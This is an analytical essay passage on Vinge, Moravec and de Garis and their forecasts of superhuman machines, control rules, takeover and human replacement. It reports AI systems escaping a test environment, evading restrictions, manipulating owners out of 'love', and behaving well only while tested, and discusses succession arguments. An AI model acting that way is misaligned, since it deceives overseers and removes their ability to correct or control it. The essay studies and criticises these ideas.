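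Some rules do make a machine less capable, since having to ask permission before every step slows it down. But a machine whose goals already matched its owner's might need few rules and lose little ability. Vinge did not consider this possibility, although Good had raised it in 1959 when he wrote about giving machines the aim of serving people. Customers also often prefer reliability to power, as a bank does not want the cleverest trading program if it might empty the bank's accounts.

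The argument is most convincing for rivals who care above all about finishing first. Suppose countries A and B are racing and have equal chances if both keep their rules or both drop them. If only one drops its rules, it has an 80% chance of finishing first. Any machine without rules has a 10% chance of killing everyone once finished.

| | A wins safely | B wins safely | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
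| Both keep their rules | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only A drops its rules | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Only B drops its rules | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Both drop their rules | 45% | 45% | 10% |

If country B keeps its rules, country A can raise its chance of a safe victory by 22 points by dropping its own, but this also raises the risk of extinction by 8 points, so a frightened government would refuse. If B has already dropped its rules, A gains 25 points and adds only 2 points of extinction risk, because B's machine already threatens everyone. On these invented numbers, Vinge's prediction holds for countries that distrust each other. It is much weaker for countries that can inspect each other's machines, a case he did not discuss.

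### Extinction, and what might be worse

After rejecting both kinds of control, Vinge asked how bad the new era could be and answered "pretty bad". He named physical extinction as one possibility and borrowed Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide that they no longer needed citizens.

Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and he asked readers to consider how people treat animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, inside machines or as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like humans, but with a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, yet they could be the closest thing left to people.

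Vinge offered no consolation about the danger, so hope had not made it seem mild to him. He gave dates for the arrival of superhuman minds, as Good had done, but did not estimate the odds that they would destroy humanity.

He then supposed that people could shape the Singularity to fit their most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. They would treat those who remained unaltered kindly, and perhaps let them feel like the masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live forever, or at least as long as the universe lasted.

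Even the happiest outcome troubled Vinge. A mind that stayed the same size would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To keep living it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the soul it had once been. If Ruth got her cure and grew for ten thousand years, the resulting being would contain everything she was, but it might feel about her as she now feels about the newborn she cannot remember being. It might also copy parts of itself or merge with others. Good had presented Utopia and extermination as alternatives, but in Vinge's essay the best outcome already involves a kind of loss.

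### Intelligence amplification

Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification", his name for using networks and interfaces to make people smarter, would be a safer route. It was already happening, and he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get full marks in any written intelligence test. He also thought it would be much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

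Vinge's suggestions were mostly modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of humans and computers, and decision software could take guidance from its users as well as give it. Artificial limbs could connect to nerves, and even a slow link to the brain would help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. The strangest proposal was to give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

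If people become the superior minds, they have no separate machine to confine or control with rules. But one of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. He was sure only that his proposals for amplifying human intelligence deserved consideration and might give people more options.

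Vinge was right to doubt that amplifying human intelligence would be safe, because amplification only changes who needs controlling. Everyone else would have to restrain the amplified few, who could talk their way out of restrictions as the prisoner could. But his comparison is too generous to machines. A machine without inherited aggression would not necessarily care about people. Turry, the machine in Tim Urban's story, kills everybody without hating anyone. An amplified human at least starts with some affection for other humans.

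Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested that amplification could help researchers keep up as the runaway approached. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "bloody baggage", and joked that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge accepted the objection. Since nobody could ban secret military research, he wanted much more public research, with as many people as possible benefiting from it. By 2010 he was saying that abrupt amplification would not be especially safe, though gradual amplification might be. He had come to rely less on amplification itself for safety, and more on slow change and wide access.

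In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge stated that he was not proposing less funding for AI research. He asked for projects that would also bring the Singularity closer through intelligence amplification. After warning of extinction, he was recommending more ways to reach the event that might cause it. This could be because hope made him less willing to act, but the essay also contains another explanation: if competition makes restraint pointless, cutting research only gives someone else the lead.

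Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 discussion presented the Singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge wrote that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" He distrusted the feeling because many successful ideologies have made both claims, whether or not they were true. He also suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". This is good evidence that he wanted the Singularity to come. That wish could have made him overrate its chances, but it does not show that he underrated its dangers.

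### "The classical frame of good and evil"

At the end of the essay, Vinge wrote that from one angle the new era would fulfil many of people's happiest dreams, as an unending place where they could truly know one another, but from another angle it was a lot like his worst case. He did not choose between these views. He wrote that the era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow links between them.

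The two pictures resemble each other, since in the worst case minds of human ability serve as parts of larger ones, and in the best case minds merge and divide as the work requires. A reader can still tell them apart by asking old moral questions, such as whether the smaller minds agreed to the arrangement, whether they suffer and whether they can leave.

Vinge's closing claim is strongest on personal identity. If Ruth merges her mind with a friend's and neither can afterwards say which memories were hers, ideas such as murder, theft and promising no longer give clear answers. Extinction does not raise this difficulty. If machines killed everybody, the victims would be separate, ordinary people, and the classical frame of good and evil would fully apply to them, as it does to the people deciding today whether to build the machines. The claim therefore explains why he felt uneasy about immortality,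 but it does not address the choice between hope and the fear of extinction.

Vinge thought that people could still start the Singularity in ways that were "less inimical than others". He also hoped that a rule he remembered from Good would survive into the new era. The rule asks people to treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, and Vinge admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it.

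Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, argued for a more hopeful view. People fear the new era, he argued, because they think of how humans treat animals. He preferred the example of bacteria, which pass genes to one another across many types, so that losers often contribute to later solutions. Similarly, when companies fail, much of their knowledge survives. Among minds that constantly merge and separate, competition could be a kind of sharing, and the world "need not be one of cold extinction". But this is reassuring only if the survival of knowledge counts as survival. A programmer would hardly think herself saved if a machine kept her programs. And people who never joined these merging minds would still be in the position of the animals.

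In his 1998 replies, Vinge weakened the claim that the new era was beyond judgement. He conceded to Hanson that a superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious part was not much deeper than a human's. If so, people could judge its conduct much as they judge one another's. In 2008, however, he told Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past the Singularity, just as a goldfish could not understand their interview.

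### Hoping for a slow transition, expecting a fast one

In his later talks, Vinge's hope depended on the speed of the transition. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a "soft takeoff", which would take years. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning, and he called it "a Very Bad Thing". In *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he again named speed as perhaps the most dangerous issue, because a fast transition would leave no time for human planning.

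He nevertheless thought the fast version plausible, even likely. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes an article he wrote for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in which one experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. To support the idea, Vinge compared it to the Slammer worm of 2003, a malicious program that infected most of its victims in about ten minutes, and to the rise of humans, who changed the world far faster than other animals could.

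In 1998 he said that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. Desirability bias would have led him to predict a slow transition, but he predicted the opposite on the question he thought mattered most for safety.

### The "psychological blindspot"

Vinge came close to making the complacency claim himself. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told computer professionals that most people have "a treacherous psychological blindspot". He said people are happy to ignore the possibility of disaster when a behaviour brings ever more magnificent rewards and nobody can quantify its catastrophic risk. He wanted his audience to discuss the threat without assuming that it must be minor because they "really really need this tech".

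Vinge was talking about microchips. Nearly everything had come to depend on them, and an event such as an electromagnetic pulse might destroy a great many at once. One of his remedies was to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation. He discussed the Singularity as a separate scenario in the same talk and did not mention the blind spot in connection with it. He offered the idea as an observation, without a study to support it, and his own conduct fits it only partly. He expected magnificent rewards from superhuman minds and had been describing the possible disaster for twelve years. But he also said he would no doubt go on "peddling the wondrous upside of computation" in his fiction.

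Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered a future in which programmers never learn to exploit powerful hardware. Large software projects fail, demand for better chips falls, and by 2040 elderly computer enthusiasts wander around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. He did not find this future reassuring, since war and environmental damage would still threaten humanity. He thought repeated collapses and recoveries much more plausible than a lasting golden age.

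Vinge had far more advice for a world without the Singularity than for one with superhuman minds. He wanted research into longer lives, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to plan that far ahead. The LessWrong post about AI researchers with "nothing to lose" relies on a similar idea. He also wanted self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, and launch costs at least ten times lower to make them possible. He explained that the Singularity makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, whereas planning could have great value if it never comes. His belief that nobody could foresee the new era therefore explains much of his silence about how to survive it.

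In the same talk he called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the Singularity only with other futures in which humanity avoids disaster, and disaster could still be more likely. He also counted the Singularity among the good outcomes, although he had admitted in September 2005 that it could itself be a catastrophe.

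### The window in 2026

Vinge stood by the dates in his essay. More than a dozen years later, he told the magazine Reason that the world was still on track, though the Singularity might not happen at all. In 2010 he repeated the window of 2005 to 2030. The following year he told Ottinger, in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011), that he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war. He died on 21 March 2024, according to Pesce's *VALE*.

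The thirty years in Vinge's abstract ended in March 2023. As of October 2026, his wider window has a little over four years left, if it includes all of 2030. Nobody has shown that any machine surpasses humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which was his test in 2007 and 2010.

The signs Vinge listed point towards the Singularity more than away from it. In 1998 he wrote that if programmers went on engineering software step by step, he would bet on stagnation. If the most powerful systems came to resemble living things, and people began to trust them despite their unpredictability, the Singularity was probably on its way. He expected this to become clear in ten or fifteen years. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from huge numbers of examples, and their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. Demand for advanced chips has also grown, whereas it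 fell in the failure scenario he described in 2007. These developments count against that scenario, but they give little indication of whether the Singularity is four years away or forty. His arguments about the prisoner and the slave do not depend on when it arrives.

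## Hans Moravec, 1988 to 2026: human replacement accepted without fear

*Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 Wired profile of Hans Moravec, quotes Vinge as saying that Moravec put "the rest of the technological optimists to shame", a remark Vinge quickly added was meant as praise. Moravec was by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in Pittsburgh, and he agreed with Vinge that machines would overtake people within decades. But while Vinge counted extinction among the bad outcomes, Moravec expected machines to make humanity extinct in its present form and thought this was the best thing people could hope for.

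Moravec came to the subject as an engineer. He spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to find its way across a room, and in 1979 he had one that succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He concluded that seeing and moving, which people do without thinking, need far more computation than abstract reasoning does. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

### Counting the brain's operations

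Many older AI researchers believed that human-level AI needed only the right program. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate at Stanford and helped to found the field, thought a 1960s mainframe was fast enough to run it. Moravec thought such a machine was ten million times too slow. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him, this disagreement was his main reason for writing *Mind Children*.

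Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and estimated how many operations a computer would need to match it. He scaled this up to ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He then worked out how much computation a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pencils through mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes to silicon chips. He graphed the trend and extended it until it reached his estimate for the brain.

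Platt's profile gives enough figures to check the arithmetic. Moravec expected that by about 2000 an affordable robot would have a computer that could perform 500 million instructions a second. His figure for the brain, ten trillion, is 20,000 times as many. Reaching it would take a little over fourteen doublings, or about 21 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. If the brain did a thousand times as much work as he thought, ten more doublings would make up the difference, adding only fifteen years. The speed of doubling matters more, because at one doubling every three years the original wait would be 43 years.

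People quote different dates for him, partly because he forecast two things. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) puts the crossing of the lines at 2028. Moravec told Bertocchini (1998), in *Interview with Hans Moravec*, that *Mind Children* had computers powerful enough for human-level AI arriving in 2030, and that his second book, *Robot* (1999), brought this forward to about 2025. He gave the robots themselves longer. They would come in four generations, which he compared to animals, and these are the dates he gave Platt:

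| Generation | Date | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Lizard | Does many different jobs, with a program for each |
| Second | 2020 | Mouse | Learns from its successes and failures |
| Third | 2030 | Monkey | Plans by simulating the world |
| Fourth | 2040 | Human | Reasons, and does every job better than people |

Moravec thought the later steps might go faster, since each one had taken evolution about half as long as the one before. He told Christopher in *Hans Moravec* that utility robots would be crawling around many homes by 2008 and the first universal robots would exist by 2018. Soon after that, sceptics would be able to argue their case with "wily conversational programs".

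The talking programs arrived before the universal robots. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) observed that language models write and reason well while robotics "remains confined to the factory". That order fits Moravec's paradox better than it fits his timetable.

### Retirement at birth

Moravec expected automation to spread from assembly lines to bookkeeping, design and eventually management, until whole companies ran without people. Since nobody would earn a wage, he proposed taxing the companies and paying everyone a pension. In the early 1990s he explained the scheme to Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. America's pension system was already heading for trouble, he said, so the government could subsidise it from company taxes and lower the retirement age in stages to birth. He admitted that redistribution went against his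 "free-market reflexes", but he saw no point in rewarding people for working harder when even their best work couldn't match a machine's.

Moravec thought the scheme could also help poor countries, which could live off taxes on robot companies as some states live off oil. Bodies like the United Nations or the World Bank would protect countries that could not protect themselves. Good had wanted the United Nations to have a larger role, controlling the world's only oracle.

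The companies would have the law built into their programming, including antitrust clauses that forced the largest to split up. Platt objected that competing machines would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, as human businesses do. Moravec conceded that a malfunction could produce "a rogue corporation", and said the law-abiding companies would have to suppress it, by force if necessary. Platt replied that this was a second set of rules, for robots that broke the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and called writing the laws and building the machines "the most important thing humanity ever does".

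Moravec was asking a lot of the lawmakers. If 1,000 companies each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of breaking the law in a way that the others missed, there would be about one undetected rogue a year. The other companies would police it poorly if they shared its weakness, and they might, because Moravec expected robots to pass on new skills as easily as people send programs over the internet. A robot could pass on a loophole in the same way.

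### The abandoned space division

In Moravec's forecast, the takeover begins with companies moving some of their work to the asteroid belt, not with a rebellion. Robots could work there because they need no air and can withstand radiation, and companies would find plentiful minerals and no regulation of noise, pollution or safety. A small colony of robots could build everything it needed, including copies of itself. People would still control the colonies through the parent companies.

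Then one company goes out of business and leaves its research division in space without supervision. The result, Moravec told Platt, would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The abandoned machines would compete with one another and turn all the local material into more machines. They would seldom fight, because fighting wastes energy "and a third entity can eat the pieces". Intelligence would be the most useful skill, so they would turn as much matter as possible into better brains, and the whole mass would become a sphere of computation that expanded towards Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless". He called this projection at least 50% probable.

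Nobody in the story has to be malicious, which makes it more believable than most tales of robot revolt. It also makes the disaster look easier to prevent. Governments could forbid self-copying factories in space, or require companies to pay in advance for shutting them down. Moravec could have answered that a single escape would be enough to cause the disaster, and that the laws would have to hold forever. But he had just called drafting those laws the great task of the century, and a company lawyer working on them would consider bankruptcy early.

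Moravec based "swift and painless" on the gap in intelligence, since people would not know what had hit them. That supports speed better than painlessness. The machines in his forecast want Earth for its materials, so people might first notice them through failing crops or a dimmer sun, and starvation hurts even when the victim does not understand its cause. People have wiped out many animals that never understood what was happening, and few of them died gently. Gwern's questions for Moravec include whether the phrase was naive. Moravec sounds less sure in *Robot*, where, according to Huxiu, machines that have evolved in space may come back and destroy what is left of their biological ancestors. He did not want this, but it does not seem to have bothered him much.

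### Parents and children

Moravec took comfort mainly in the idea that the machines would be humanity's children. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes a 1987 text that opens "This is the end" and looks forward to machines calling themselves "our descendants", which people could be proud to hear. *Mind Children* has the same mixture of tones. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay hostile to Moravec's project, opens with the passage in which he promises "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

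When Platt called this humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. He told Bertocchini that in one respect robots would resemble people more closely than babies do, because human thought would shape them, whereas unconscious chemistry shapes a baby. He said "it is the tune that matters, not the platter", comparing the change from DNA to another medium with the change from vinyl records to CDs.

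The comparison with parents leaves out how the parents die. Parents who accept that their children will outlive them would have died anyway, and they haven't agreed to be killed by their children. The takeover would kill people of every age, including children.

The comparison with records works best for a different idea of Moravec's, the transfer of a person's mind to a machine. He imagined a robot surgeon that removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the skull is empty and the patient is still thinking. When a classmate at school denied that machines could be human, Moravec had asked when the humanness would disappear if artificial parts replaced the brain's neurons one at a time. If Ruth, the programmer with the muscle disease, had this surgery, she might reasonably say that she had survived. But the machines that come back from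 the asteroid belt were never Ruth or anyone else. Even if Moravec's argument about neurons is sound, it doesn't show that these machines would continue her life.

A wish to be remembered or to leave good work behind is easier to satisfy, and strangers can satisfy it. Machines could do so only if they cared about some of the things people care about, and Moravec thought they would. He expected the first generations to start with human "values, skills and dreams". In *Robot*, he suggested that humanity use its position as founder to keep the machines on Earth "tame", with supporting people as their most basic motive. He compared them to dutiful children who look after ageing parents.

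Moravec's own forecast undermines this. The machines that take over are the wild ones, which by then have competed for matter and energy for many generations with nobody to correct them. Selection would favour whatever helped them win. Kindness towards a distant, slow species on a planet full of useful material would be a handicap unless every competitor had it. The human trait most likely to survive is the drive to compete, which the companies originally gave them.

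The tame robots are also less reassuring than they sound. Moravec told Blair that a robot could estimate what makes its owner happy and adjust its behaviour accordingly, and that robots with models of psychology would call this love. By the fourth generation, he told Platt, such a machine would explain "why something that you want to do isn't what you should do", because it loved its owner. An honest friend does that, but so would a manipulator, and the machine would be more intelligent than the owner it advised. In 1970, Good had described a machine that took power in this way.

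### "Much more likely to resurrect us"

Moravec also expected the machines to bring people back to life. They would be interested in their makers for the same reason people are interested in the origins of life, and with enough computing power they could trace atomic events backwards and simulate human civilisation in every detail. He told Platt that this would take them very little effort, and that in the long term they were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are".

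In an excerpt from an unfinished book that accompanies Blair's interview, Moravec tried to calculate whether the machines would have room for the people they absorbed. He used the Bekenstein bound, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein's limit on how much information can fit into a given space with a given amount of energy. He concluded that the bits available in a single human body could hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. As the sphere of machines expanded, it would memorise everything it consumed, and the people inside would go on living, unaware that they had become "living memories" in a larger mind.

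If he was right about capacity, the obstacle would be collecting the information, not storing it. Machines might scan people who are alive when the machines arrive, but they would have to reconstruct the dead from traces, and many of those traces are gone. For example, sunlight that reflected off a face in 1995 is now more than thirty light years away, and no machine can catch up with it.

The machines would also need a reason to treat their copies well. Biologists find the first living cells fascinating but feel no duty to make them comfortable. Moravec joked that the machines could use data compression to leave out "the redundant stuff that isn't important", but he did not say who would decide what was important. A simulation accurate to the last atom would have the opposite problem, because Ruth would have her muscle disease again every time someone ran it.

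Moravec also thought that people living now were almost certainly in a copy of human history, because the machines would recreate that history many times, while the original happened at most once. If they ran a thousand copies, only one in 1,001 of the people who seemed to be living in 1995 would be in the original. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines would want to run the copies, which is in doubt. Living in a simulation would not make people safer either, since they could still suffer and lose everything they have. Moravec more or less accepted this when he said that people inside the scenario "can't help but play by the rules".

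### Doomed anyway, and impossible to stop

Moravec also had reasons for calm that did not depend on what the machines would be like. He told Platt that biological humanity could not last in any case. The climate might change drastically, the sun might become unstable, or disease or a comet might kill everyone. "Sooner or later," he said, "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." He said only a humanity that had changed itself fundamentally could survive.

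The problem with this argument is timing. The last asteroid to cause a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago, while Moravec expected machines to outdo people at every job by 2040. If natural disasters had a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in any century, taking an extra hundred years to make the machines safer would add only that much risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from the machines by even one percentage point, which is a hundred times as much. The tame robots could also help in the meantime, since companies with factories in the asteroid belt would be well placed to deflect a comet.

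His last argument, which Vinge had also made, was that nobody could stop the process. He told Platt that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". He told Bertocchini that stopping had become practically impossible 10,000 years ago, when the first agricultural civilisations began to compete, and that a war against the machines would be "a war against society". He recommended steering the process instead.

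Platt asked about the rights of people who did not love the boulder. Moravec answered that they would get used to it, and would have a choice in any case, since the free market would offer them a cleaning robot that they could buy or not. But he had just said that progress, like evolution, "is inflicted on people". Ruth might sensibly buy a robot to lift what her muscles no longer can, and her money would help pay for the next generation of robots, but nobody would ever ask her whether she wanted a successor.

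Inevitability also does not make the outcome good. A patient with an incurable illness may decide not to waste time on quack remedies, but he has no reason to be glad of the illness. And Moravec did not really believe that people were helpless, because he thought they could write the laws and give the early machines their motives. If people can make the machines tame, they might also be able to slow their development.

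### Weizenbaum and Penrose

Moravec's harshest critic was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. The two men also debated in Germany, before an audience that clearly sided with Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum said that Moravec was talking about the genocide of biological humanity. According to Infobae, Moravec replied that no species lasts for ever, but according to Huxiu he only thought this.

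The comparison with Hitler's book is unfair to Moravec. He did not hate anyone or want anybody killed, and he hoped everyone would enjoy a long, luxurious retirement before being replaced. But Weizenbaum had a serious point, because readers who learn to see their own replacement as natural progress may resist it less. Moravec's reply doesn't answer the charge of genocide, because courts distinguish killings from other deaths even though everyone dies eventually.

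Penrose (1990) reviewed Moravec's book in *Matter Over Mind* for The New York Review of Books and, as Platt noticed, twice used the word "horrific" for its ideas. Penrose also disagreed with Moravec about what minds are. He had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. Moravec told Christopher that he respected Penrose's physics but that Penrose had got hold of "the wrong end of the stick". He argued to Bertocchini that evolution had built the brain by trial and error from a small range of electrochemical signals, and said he knew of no credible hint that a powerful enough computer could not emulate it.

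This reply is convincing about what machines will be able to do, but it does less to settle whether they will feel anything, and succession is much easier to welcome if they do. Good had given a world of unconscious machines a value of zero. Moravec told Platt that a robot could be programmed to act as if it were conscious and to claim that it was, and asked how anyone could then prove otherwise. But a claim written by a programmer is no evidence either way. Moravec's argument about replacing neurons offers more support, though only for machines that work as brains do, and the wild machines in space might no longer do so after rebuilding themselves for their own reasons.

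### The wish and the proof

Towards the end of the profile, Platt wonders which came first, Moravec's desire to become more than human or his proof that it was a good idea. His childhood suggests the desire came first. When Moravec was four, his father helped him build a little man out of a construction set, and he was thrilled when turning a crank made it dance. He built his first robot at ten. He told Blair that as a child he had been very disappointed to realise he was not a robot. When Platt asked what made his passion so extreme, Moravec said that he had been breast-fed, then that his endorphin levels might be "misadjusted".

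The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, but Vinge distrusted the same pull when he felt it on reading that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Moravec held both beliefs for decades and joked when Platt asked about it.

Moravec's dates show little sign of wishful thinking, since he twice postponed them after further work. In the 1970s he hoped for human-level machines by the mid-1980s. In about 1978 he did a more careful calculation and added some twenty years. He later collected 100 data points on the history of computers and postponed the date again.

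Moravec took comfort in what he expected to follow. The takeover would be painless, and the machines would keep something of human values and stay interested in people long enough to bring back the dead. If these three hopes were independent and each had an even chance, all three would come true one time in eight. The true chance could be higher, because a machine that kept human values would be more likely to be gentle and to stay interested in its makers. Moravec gave odds for the takeover itself but not for any of these hopes.

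### Back in public

Moravec stopped publishing and giving talks a few years after *Robot*. He later explained that he was tired of travelling around persuading people and preferred to build the future at Seegrid, a company he had co-founded to make industrial robots. Interest in his ideas still grew. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), published in The Guardian on 31 May, begins at a dinner party in Silicon Valley where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He called them lucky to have been born at a time when they could upload their minds instead. Wright's September article connects Moravec with the technology executives who now expect humanity to step aside.

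Others have been as blunt as Moravec. Lovely reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Google's co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by it as "speciesist". The AI researcher Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession". De Garis called people with such views Cosmists.

Moravec reappeared in July 2026, when New York magazine published a long profile by Dan Kagan-Kans, whom he had agreed to see in April. Infobae and Huxiu both retell it. He is 77 and lives in a retirement community in Pennsylvania. Myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the body attacks the connections between nerves and muscles, keeps him in a reclining chair for most of the day, and he passes the time discussing nuclear power and starships with ChatGPT, his "artificial friend". He thinks his forecast is more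 or less on track and the rest of it will come true soon.

Moravec admits to one large mistake. He had expected engineers to build advanced machines with handwritten modules, each permitting or forbidding particular behaviour, so that people would decide every detail of the machines' goals. Neural networks, which learn from data, seemed to him to copy a structure that nobody understood, much as islanders after the war built bamboo control towers hoping that aeroplanes would land. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He was astonished when a program built on Hinton's ideas could pass for human in conversation.

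Moravec says that networks already find ways around the restrictions people place on them, so restrictions will not work very well and people will have to make way for the machines, which will evolve alongside one another. Infobae thought events had proved him right, because two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, had just escaped from an isolated test environment. The escape shows that one company's precautions failed, but not that no precautions could succeed or that companies must keep building such machines until some do.

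In 1998 he had told Bertocchini that the machines on Earth could be tame because their makers would shape their motives. He has now given up that premise but kept the conclusion. He never expected the machines in space to stay tame, but losing control of those on Earth would take away the long retirement he had promised. If that promise had been a main reason for his calm, losing it should have worried him. Kagan-Kans found him as calm as ever, and a little embarrassed by his youthful excitement.

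### Complacency, or another idea of loss

Moravec never overlooked the danger or thought it small, but he differed from others in how little of it he counted as a loss. He told Bertocchini that the evolution of life was "the most interesting thing around" and that he wanted it to continue with the utmost vigour. By that standard, a species succeeded if it produced better successors and failed tragically if it chose to stay as it was. Even species that died out without descendants had been useful, because they had shown which paths led nowhere.

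Most people would reject this standard because it gives no weight to anyone's wish to go on living. But holding it is not a factual mistake, so evidence about AI could not correct it. Moravec's latest interview suggests that he really does hold it. He does not expect to see the postbiological age and no longer wants to upload his mind, which sounds to him uncomfortable and rather painful. He says that even in the 1990s he did not expect to live long enough for it, though he may misremember, since in 1995 he told Platt how wonderful it would be to extend human life. He now hopes for nothing from the machines for himself but still accepts that they will replace people, so the hope of escaping death can't be what sustains his belief.

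Hope probably did affect how bad Moravec thought the transition to that future would be. Someone who cared only about the successors would not need the takeover to be painless, or the machines to be fond of people and bring them back. Moravec predicted all of this on thin evidence when Platt kept asking him what would happen to everyone else. Here he most resembles the person the complacency claim describes, because he described the harm as milder but no less likely.

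Moravec's actions are harder to interpret. When Christopher asked whether he was doing all he could to help the robot revolution along, he answered, "Yes, in every day, in every way." He had called the laws for these machines the most important work humanity would ever do, but he spent his career teaching robots to get around factories. He believed the revolution would happen whatever he did, which is a reason to build robots that doesn't depend on hope. He may also have preferred working on robots to working on law.

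## Hugo de Garis: a builder who predicted a war over his own goal

Hugo de Garis hoped for much the same successors to humanity as Moravec did. Moravec accepted humanity's replacement calmly, but the prospect kept de Garis awake at night. De Garis predicted that people would go to war over whether to build godlike machines, and that the war would kill billions. He was also trying to build early versions of these machines. He called for a world conference on the subject in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), an article in AI Magazine, and worked on the forecast for the next twenty years.

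### Evolving circuits that nobody understood

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and studied mathematics and theoretical physics. At 40, bored with computing jobs in industry, he began a doctorate in AI in Brussels. There he bred small neural networks, programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. De Garis (2001) explains how he did this in an early version of *The Artilect War*, the book published in 2005.

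Each network had 16 artificial neurons, and every neuron sent signals to all 16, including itself, which made 256 connections. Eight binary digits recorded the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 digits described a whole network. A computer could start with 100 random strings, build a network from each, and use each network to move a pair of stick legs on a screen. It kept the strings whose legs walked farthest, copied them with random changes, deleted the rest and repeated the process hundreds of times. This produced a network that could make the legs walk, although nobody had designed it.

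In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about chips that change their wiring according to a string of digits, and he realised he could breed circuits directly in hardware, at electronic speed. The following year, when most researchers were working with tens or hundreds of artificial neurons, he announced that he would build a brain with a billion of them by 2001. People laughed at him. In 2001 he was working with nearly 100 million, using a special machine, one of only four, that the engineer Michael Korkin had built.

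De Garis usually didn't try to find out how his evolved circuits worked, because there were too many and each was too complicated. He saw this as the great strength of the method, since evolution could produce things more complex than any engineer could design. It also frightened him, because if the builders can't explain what a machine does now, they can't predict what it will do after it has kept changing itself. He argued that Asimov's rules against harming people would not help, because a random change could remove them and a clever enough machine could undo them.

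De Garis already held this view in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989. He accepted that people would build obedient machines with some intelligence, but thought it naive to expect obedience from one that could experiment on its own structure. Its "moral circuits" might change until it felt no sympathy for people. He had already rejected both the docile machine on which Good's hopes depended and the idea that engineers would write a robot's motives by hand, which Moravec has only recently given up.

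His argument goes too far in one respect. People bred dogs to be friendly without knowing anything about their brains, and an engineer could likewise reward obedience as well as walking. But a machine cleverer than its testers, unlike a dog, might work out that it was being tested and behave well until the tests were over. Breeding for obedience therefore becomes less reliable just when obedience starts to matter.

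### The artilect and its three camps

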